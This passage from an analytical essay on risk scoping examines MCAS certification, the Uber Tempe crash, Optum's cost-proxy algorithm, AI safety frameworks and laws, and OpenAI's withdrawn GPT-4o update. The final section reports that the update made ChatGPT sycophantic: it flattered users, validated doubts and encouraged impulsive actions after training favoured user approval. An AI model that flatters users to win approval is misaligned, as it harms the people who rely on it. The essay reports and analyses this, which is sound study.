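Small differences in matching can change the estimate a lot. If the auditors in the invented example had matched 8 hazards instead of 10, the estimated number missed would rise from 5 to 10.5, and if they had matched 12, it would fall to 2. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects their inspections missed, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the method tends to produce some extreme overestimates and underestimates.

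A more basic problem is that two teams with the same framing tend to find the same hazards. Suppose the assistant has 60 hazards, but both teams are told to look for wrong advice, which covers only 30 of them. The teams could still produce lists of 20 and 15 hazards with 10 in common. The formula would again give a total of 30 hazards, which implies that the teams missed 5, when they missed 35.

The estimate can be far too low even if the framing only partly hides some hazards. Suppose each team finds 80% of the 30 hazards that fit its instructions and 10% of the 30 that don't. On average, each team lists 27 hazards, and 19.5 of those appear on both lists. The estimated total is 27 × 27 / 19.5, or about 37. Together the teams have found 34.5, so by this formula they missed about 3, when they actually missed more than 25.

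The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) describes a similar pattern in lists of homicides. Well-known victims, and those killed in a city in daylight in front of witnesses, are more likely to appear on every list. The lists may therefore overlap heavily because they tend to include the same victims, not because they are nearly complete.

Caseley and colleagues treat the contractors' shared requirements and safety standard as reasons for more confidence in the comparison. Sharing these does make the comparison fairer, but it also makes the two searches less independent, so the final estimate of 0.9 missed hazards is probably too low.

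Giving the teams different starting points, such as HAZOP for one and interviews with patients for the other, can cause the opposite error. If each method mostly finds hazards that the other can't, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. This is the safer mistake for a clinic deciding whether to keep looking. Neither version of the estimate measures U, because both count hazards without weighing them.

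### When surprises and critics break a narrow scope

People sometimes discover that a scope was too narrow without having planned a search. The Castle Bravo explosion immediately exposed the gap in its designers' model. Lord Kelvin, who did not know about radioactivity, estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its rate of heat loss. According to Ord and colleagues, scientists quickly updated such models once they learned that radioactive decay produces heat.

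Outsiders can also find a gap before any harm occurs. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the US relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument. People can only exist on a planet that has survived, so they would observe a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. Their corrected estimate put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so a gap in the reasoning doesn't always mean the danger is large.

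Papers about the microscopic black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might produce assumed that these would evaporate immediately. Physicists then suggested using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate at all, and critics asked what would happen if they didn't. A later safety analysis gave three separate arguments in response, so that if one failed, the next would still apply.

These cases depend on somebody observing the surprise and on the listed explanations fitting it badly. A bomb with about twice the expected yield meets both conditions, because nobody could overlook it or attribute it to normal variation. Neither condition is guaranteed in the clinic, where a patient who stays at home and gets worse may look like someone whose illness took its course.

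Critics need to see the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom could find the flaw in the collider's safety argument because they could read the argument. The criticism also has to reach someone who can order new work, and in time. Five years was soon enough at the collider because no disaster occurred, but it would be far too late for patients waiting for care.

The clinic can recognise a surprise more easily if it decides beforehand what would count as one. It could compare emergency admissions among patients the assistant reassures with admissions among similar patients from the year before. It would need to arrange access to the hospital's records and list the reassured patients from the first day.

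## How organisations carry the first classification forward

Even if the clinic gets the hospital's records, somebody has to read them, and organisations give most of their attention to the hazards they have rated high. They therefore have fewer chances to correct a rating that is wrongly low.

Suppose an organisation has rated 100 minor hazards "high" and 100 serious ones "low". It reviews the high-rated hazards every quarter and the low-rated ones once a year, and each review has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. After a year, about 6 of the overrated hazards are still misrated, compared with 50 of the underrated ones. Although the original errors were evenly split, most of the remaining ones understate the risk. If the same people do every review, the extra reviews help less and the gap shrinks.

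### The first rating of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented example. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions.

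The NTSB, the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had rated the hazards of its MCAS software. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that manufacturers classify a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and that the safety requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training depend on the class. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload.

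That rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded. It defined the hazard as MCAS activating by mistake, regardless of the cause, so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. None of the crews, including one that landed safely the day before the first crash, responded as Boeing had assumed.

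The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also asked experts from NASA and ten national and regional aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumed pilot response to guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

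The reviewers found no studies that supported these times. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so the usual assumption needed no evidence.

### More power under the same rating

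MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016 and let the software activate at lower speeds, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall.

This change made the pilots' reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser reaches 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds, so a single faulty activation would have ended before pilots were assumed to respond. Reaching 2.5 degrees takes about 9.3 seconds, and the first activations on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds. MCAS could also start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, and on the first accident flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

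The NTSB reports that Boeing rechecked the rating by having pilots evaluate the revised software in a motion simulator, and kept the same classification. The NTSB describes simulator assessments of MCAS activating to its maximum authority, but the Indonesian accident report, in findings reproduced by AirInsight, concludes that the tests never let the stabiliser reach 2.5 degrees. Some tests may have used the earlier limit, which could explain the difference. AirlineRatings reports that the Indonesian investigators blamed the lower classification for Boeing's failure to test the full movement or repeated activations.

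The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, or adequately reviewed the assumptions behind them.

Classification also affected how reliable the system had to be. Boeing classified an MCAS failure as "hazardous" if it happened in a less common part of the flight envelope (the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly). That classification limited the probability of such a failure to 1 in 10 million. But Boeing multiplied the chance of failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope, so the system itself could fail with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The reviewers thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Boeing rated the complete loss of MCAS as "minor", a class that requires no quantitative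 analysis.

### How MCAS escaped independent review

The FAA concentrates its own work on features that seem new or important. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system and said it would activate only in limited conditions. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the FAA paid little attention to MCAS in its reviews because Boeing hadn't flagged it as a significant change.

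The FAA can also delegate certification tasks to the manufacturer's staff. The House Transportation Committee reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In 2015, the FAA had decided to keep approval of the stabiliser safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but it handed that approval to Boeing in December 2016, nine months after MCAS became more powerful. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on features that needed special attention, and none was specifically about MCAS.

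Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff observed the revised software during flight tests. Both accounts may be true. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, FAA test pilots knew of the change, but the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment said he didn't know about the increased power when he recommended delegating oversight of the system.

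The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if FAA staff had been fully informed, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The Review made this judgment after the crashes, so it may be too confident.

The "major" rating was only one reason for the lack of scrutiny. The FAA also had too few specialists on the project, and information about MCAS reached different groups in fragments. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, so the failure is hard to dismiss as simple rule-breaking.

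### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People may also defend an early classification because they chose it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played executives who funded one of two company divisions. When the chosen division did badly, students who had made the choice gave it more money than students who were told someone else had made it. The experiment supports having someone else review a safety rating, but it can't show how much difference that would make, because safety ratings involve different incentives.

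A safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, may encourage the same tendency. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

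Leveson, the developer of STPA, argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they look for supporting evidence. She would have them look for ways it is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can see the assumptions in a written argument, and that authors can be required to include the strongest evidence against their own claim. Haddon-Cave recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

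The 737 MAX partly supports the defenders, because its certification depended mainly on showing compliance with detailed rules, and a comfortable assumption still survived. But Leveson's advice applies to any type of document. A reviewer told to find a way for MCAS to crash the aircraft would have had a reason to simulate the faulty sensor.

### Risk classes in AI law

The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties for AI systems on those it classes as "high-risk". Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation.

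Emergency patient triage is on the high-risk list. If a provider sells the clinic's assistant as a triage tool, it must set up a risk management system, keep detailed documentation and design the assistant for human oversight. If it sells the same software for answering routine messages, it may avoid these duties, although medical device rules could still bring the assistant into the high-risk class. The Act also lets a provider conclude, if it documents its reasons, that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task.

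The provider of a high-risk system has to consider risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes predictable uses outside the intended purpose, such as a patient describing a heart attack in a tool meant for prescriptions. But that duty comes with the high-risk class, and foreseeable misuse doesn't necessarily put a system in that class. A "routine" assistant doesn't automatically become a triage system in law because a patient predictably uses it in an emergency. Ziosi and colleagues warn that poorly specified categories can lead to systems being misclassified as low risk, and that companies may game definitions to reduce their obligations.

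The Act offers one way to reopen a classification. If the clinic changes the assistant's intended purpose so that the assistant becomes high-risk, the clinic takes on the provider's duties. This rule covers a deliberate change better than a gradual one, in which patients start using the assistant for increasingly serious problems.

US state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, define the risks they cover first by the scale of harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carrying out a cyberattack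 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly reserves its framework duties for mass casualties or damage on the scale of $1 billion. Delayed care that harms one patient at a time would fall outside both laws' definitions, even if the total eventually exceeded 50 people. Other laws may cover those patients, but a developer could comply with these two without looking for this kind of harm.

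*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The possible fine makes developers' promises more credible, but it may also give them a reason to promise less.

### What AI companies track

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the frameworks monitor two to four areas of risk. For five leading developers, the main risks in the versions scored were:

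| Company | Main risks named | Score for risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | 32% |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks | 26% |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale scams | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, models that evade oversight | 22% |
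| xAI | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | 22% |

AI companies may treat the same risk very differently. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that OpenAI has two levels of cyber threshold, while Anthropic's framework describes a dangerous cyber capability without assigning it a risk level. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the abilities a model would need. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledge cyber risk but set no threshold.

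The lists also change. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, and that September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which overlaps with persuasion.

xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which its final version of August 2025 removed. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. By January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found, the company was relying on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber risks. Anthropic replaced the version in the table in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained this change, but Stelling and colleagues note that companies often don't, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a framework has become weaker or better informed.

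All 12 companies' frameworks also scored only 0% to 10% on committing to a process for identifying new areas of risk before deployment. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 said red-teaming might reveal some, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a search designed to find them. Meta did better on identifying new risks after deployment because it planned periodic threat-modelling exercises and allowed for "entirely new risk domains". But it would add a new risk only once a model could enable a complete threat scenario, so it could miss earlier signs.

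These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work that the framework didn't mention. Scoring also involves judgment, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. But a few harsh judgments are unlikely to explain near-zero scores for all 12 companies. The scores are good evidence that the frameworks don't commit companies to an open search, but weaker evidence that no company carries one out.

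### The case for a short list

Companies have reasonable arguments for tracking only a few risks. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A threshold that can stop a launch needs a test that people trust. A company with few specialists may also do more good by studying biological weapons well than 30 risks badly. Cohere excludes autonomous AI and self-replication partly because research on their likelihood is "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

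Stelling and colleagues object that companies rarely explain why they exclude certain risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on this. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including risks, but don't show why the excluded risks fail to meet them.

The criteria can also make it harder to correct a decision to exclude a risk. If a company excludes a risk because nobody can measure it, the company has less reason to develop a measurement, and the risk may still be unmeasurable at the next review. The "instantaneous or irremediable" test is also more likely to include sudden disasters than harms that build up, such as emotional dependence or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.

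A short list of risks is easier to justify as a basis for stopping a launch than as a limit on what anyone investigates. A company could keep strict thresholds for three risks and still let a small team investigate others. Ziosi and colleagues add that company frameworks focus more on what models can do than on how people access them and where they use them. A search limited to dangerous capabilities could miss a harm that an ordinary capability causes in a clinic.

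### Comparing risk with a moving baseline

Some frameworks judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a chosen baseline. This can be useful because withholding a model may protect few people if a rival already offers the same dangerous ability to everyone. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed weaker safeguards in such a case, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause, and Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

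Risk can accumulate because each release can become part of the next baseline. Suppose companies accept any model that raises the total risk by no more than 10%. After ten releases at that limit, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original, although no single increase looked large. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They compare marginal risk with a European transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That principle also uses a moving baseline, but it doesn't allow each new system to be slightly worse.

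This is an argument about what the clauses permit, and nobody has measured how much they have raised the total risk. A company could avoid the problem by reporting both the increase in risk since the last model, which shows the effect of its own decision, and the total increase since a fixed date, which shows the combined effect of a series of such decisions.

### Rules for reopening a rating

Several AI companies already schedule repeat tests. Naver's framework calls for an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Microsoft's calls for one at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies they assessed at 10% or less for evaluation frequency. But a company can repeat its test for cyberattacks without reconsidering whether cyberattacks, or any other risks, belong on the list of what it tests for, so its framework needs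 a separate rule for reviewing that list.

Under the FAA's long-standing Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to reassess the changed parts and any areas they affect, but not the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with cumulative effects, interactions between systems and human factors. It recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its crew. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also recommended updating the rule, and it still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026.

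MCAS also shows that a trigger alone isn't enough. The 2016 change prompted a new simulator evaluation, but it kept the old rating. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It still relied on pilots to contain the failure. The NTSB reports that data from the second accident flight were consistent with the crew switching off the stabiliser's electric trim, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the crew had to keep pulling back to stay level. The data indicated that the electric trim was no longer switched off shortly before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

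The review after the second crash went further. FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues. By then the aircraft had been grounded and several independent bodies had examined it, so we can't tell which of these made the review go further. There is also no comparison with similar aircraft whose makers used different reopening rules. The case suggests that a review should change how people examine the hazard, but it doesn't show how often such reviews succeed.

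The clinic could write down what each low rating depends on. Suppose it rates the risk of delayed care as low because the nurse reads every forwarded message within two hours. The rating should expire if she falls behind for a week, if the supplier replaces the model, or if the clinic lets the assistant book appointments. Someone who didn't choose the original rating should redo the assessment, starting with what could stop the nurse from reading messages within two hours.

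## Three deployments whose scope missed the harm

The clinic's assistant is hypothetical, so nobody can check whether a wider scope would have protected its patients. Three real deployments allow something closer to that check: a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, an algorithm that helped choose which patients got extra care, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Some of them support the claim that a narrow scope caused the harm much better than others.

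### A self-driving car and a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash.

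Uber's defined scope allowed the car to drive itself on mapped routes along urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph, in daylight or darkness and in most weather. The software also had a built-in scope for what the car might meet. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and gave most classes a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle already in one. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still use a person's measured movement to predict that they would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

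Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while testing. The final report says "routinely" in one place and "occasionally" in another. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but did not design its software to account for them.

Accident records gave less warning. They showed no pedestrian injuries on that stretch of road in ten years, and Uber's cars had not hit a pedestrian in any of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. A team that worked only from these records could easily have given jaywalkers a low priority, but interviewing the operators would have given it a reason not to.

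The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
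| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions were the evidence that she was walking across the road. Without them, the software treated her as stationary, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would stay in the next lane. It therefore didn't predict that she would be in front of the car until she was almost there.

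With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although police found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. When avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software suppressed braking for one second. The delay allowed time for the software to rule out a false alarm and for the operator to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

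The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph, because the braking had little time to build up.

By then, Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In autumn 2017, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car, because a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events and having one operator per car let the company run more cars. Together, these decisions left one person to catch whatever the software missed.

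The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. Distraction was also a known hazard. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings from its in-car cameras, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still identified 18 operators who broke its phone rules.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed through weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing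 factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to predict pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. The simulation shows that a redesign could have prevented the crash, but the new version also included other changes, and its developers already knew what had gone wrong.

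Adding jaywalkers to the design might not have been enough. The new goal applies only to an object classified as a pedestrian, and the old software never classified her as one. The NTSB gives two reasons that aren't fully consistent: she was away from a crosswalk, and identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. If the second is the main reason, keeping her earlier positions would have helped more than adding a goal.

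A wider scope could also have included the combination of a software mistake and a distracted operator, which would have been a reason to keep the Volvo system running. In Volvo's own simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its emergency braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The technical conflict was solvable, since Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes.

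The main rival explanation is the operator's behaviour. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, so she would probably have survived if a more careful operator had been using the same software. But the distraction isn't entirely separate from the scope, because Uber designed the system to depend on human attention and didn't adequately assess the risk of that attention failing.

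### Medical need measured by cost

The second case comes from US health care, where many health systems offer extra nursing help and appointments to patients with complex needs and use algorithms to find those patients. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies one of these algorithms as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. Its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

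A cost target leaves out illness that doesn't lead to spending. A patient who can't get time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors may be very ill and cost little. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

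The information needed to notice this already existed. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, and the hospital's records contained diagnoses and test results. But the obvious test of the algorithm was reassuring. Among patients with the median risk score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

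The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

To estimate how many places this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm might not achieve this, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients actually had in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no algorithm could know beforehand.

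A second experiment is more informative about scope. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores in data that they had held back from training:

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
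|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for about two-fifths more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the cost. None of the algorithms used data about race.

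This is the closest of the three cases to a direct test of reframing, because the target changed while the patients, data and training method stayed the same. Changing the target strongly affected who would be selected. But the study reframed the question for an algorithm rather than a team of assessors, so it can't show how many assessors would have chosen a different target if someone had raised the problem. It also didn't follow patients to see whether the new selection made them healthier.

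The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data for almost 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer replaced the target with an index combining predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Human review corrected little of this. Doctors at the hospital received information about patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have given 26.9%. By this measure, the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap between random choice and choice by predicted illness, and even that improvement was not statistically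 significant in Obermeyer and colleagues' test. Eligibility rules may have limited what the doctors could do, so this doesn't measure their judgment alone.

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost. That is a fair objection to judging enrolment from the scores alone. It is less convincing for the hospital in the study, where Black patients still made up a much smaller share of those enrolled than they would have if patients had been selected by illness. Other hospitals may have used the scores differently.

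Another explanation is that the programme's buyers wanted to reduce costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice partly for this reason, and note that the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to compare ten widely used algorithms. Predicting total cost would be much easier to defend if a hospital cared only about total spending. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other spending, so even a hospital that wanted to save money might have done better by predicting avoidable cost. The industry's habit of predicting total cost probably made that alternative harder to notice.

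*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returns to this case to compare simple and complex algorithms trained on cost, judging them by whether they identify people who later have at least three chronic diseases. It argues more generally that extra data can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the real outcome. A team that responds to poor results by collecting more data may therefore make the problem worse if it keeps the wrong target.

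*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalyses synthetic data released with the original study. It finds that using cost as a stand-in for illness produces substantially different error rates for people in the care programme and people outside it, so one correction may not suit both groups. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness. The true racial gap could therefore be larger than the measured one.

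Checking a target can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, were enough for its method to pick the less biased target. Although the method's developers already knew which answer to expect, and someone still has to propose the alternative targets, the amount of data needed is a weak excuse for not checking.

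Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told US senators that many of the biased algorithms were still in use after the fix was published, and that developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He wanted public health programmes to require an accurate description of what each algorithm predicts. He also pointed out that the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. A hospital that checks only for a racial gap could therefore miss the harm to these patients.

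### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company published two articles explaining what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before a release, OpenAI tested a model's abilities in areas such as mathematics and coding, checked it for harmful answers, and assessed severe risks such as help with weapons. Experienced staff also tried each model by hand, and a small share of users tried it in a comparison with the existing version. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already required its models to avoid it.

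The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4o in August 2024, a document describing the model's tests and risks, discussed the possibility that users could become emotionally reliant on the model. In March 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the results of a four-week trial with 981 people, in which heavier users reported more loneliness and dependence. The trial didn't randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so lonely people may have used it more. OpenAI later acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of how it decided on releases.

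The update's training gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. User approval had become a proxy for user benefit, much as cost had become a proxy for medical need.

Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and the users in the comparison liked the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and finished the rollout on 25 April. By 27 April, the company had decided the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it began withdrawing it the next day. It said the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

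A launch test for sycophancy would have quantified the expert testers' concern. It could plausibly have delayed the release, depending on where OpenAI set the threshold and whether it let a bad score outweigh users' approval. The company has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

An experiment published later that year helps explain why the user comparison was so reassuring. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic model. People who used the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A test of what users like can therefore favour harmful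 behaviour that a safety team should be looking for.

OpenAI began reporting sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. On its own test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its standard safety tests for future models. It had described emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card about 14 months earlier. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people.

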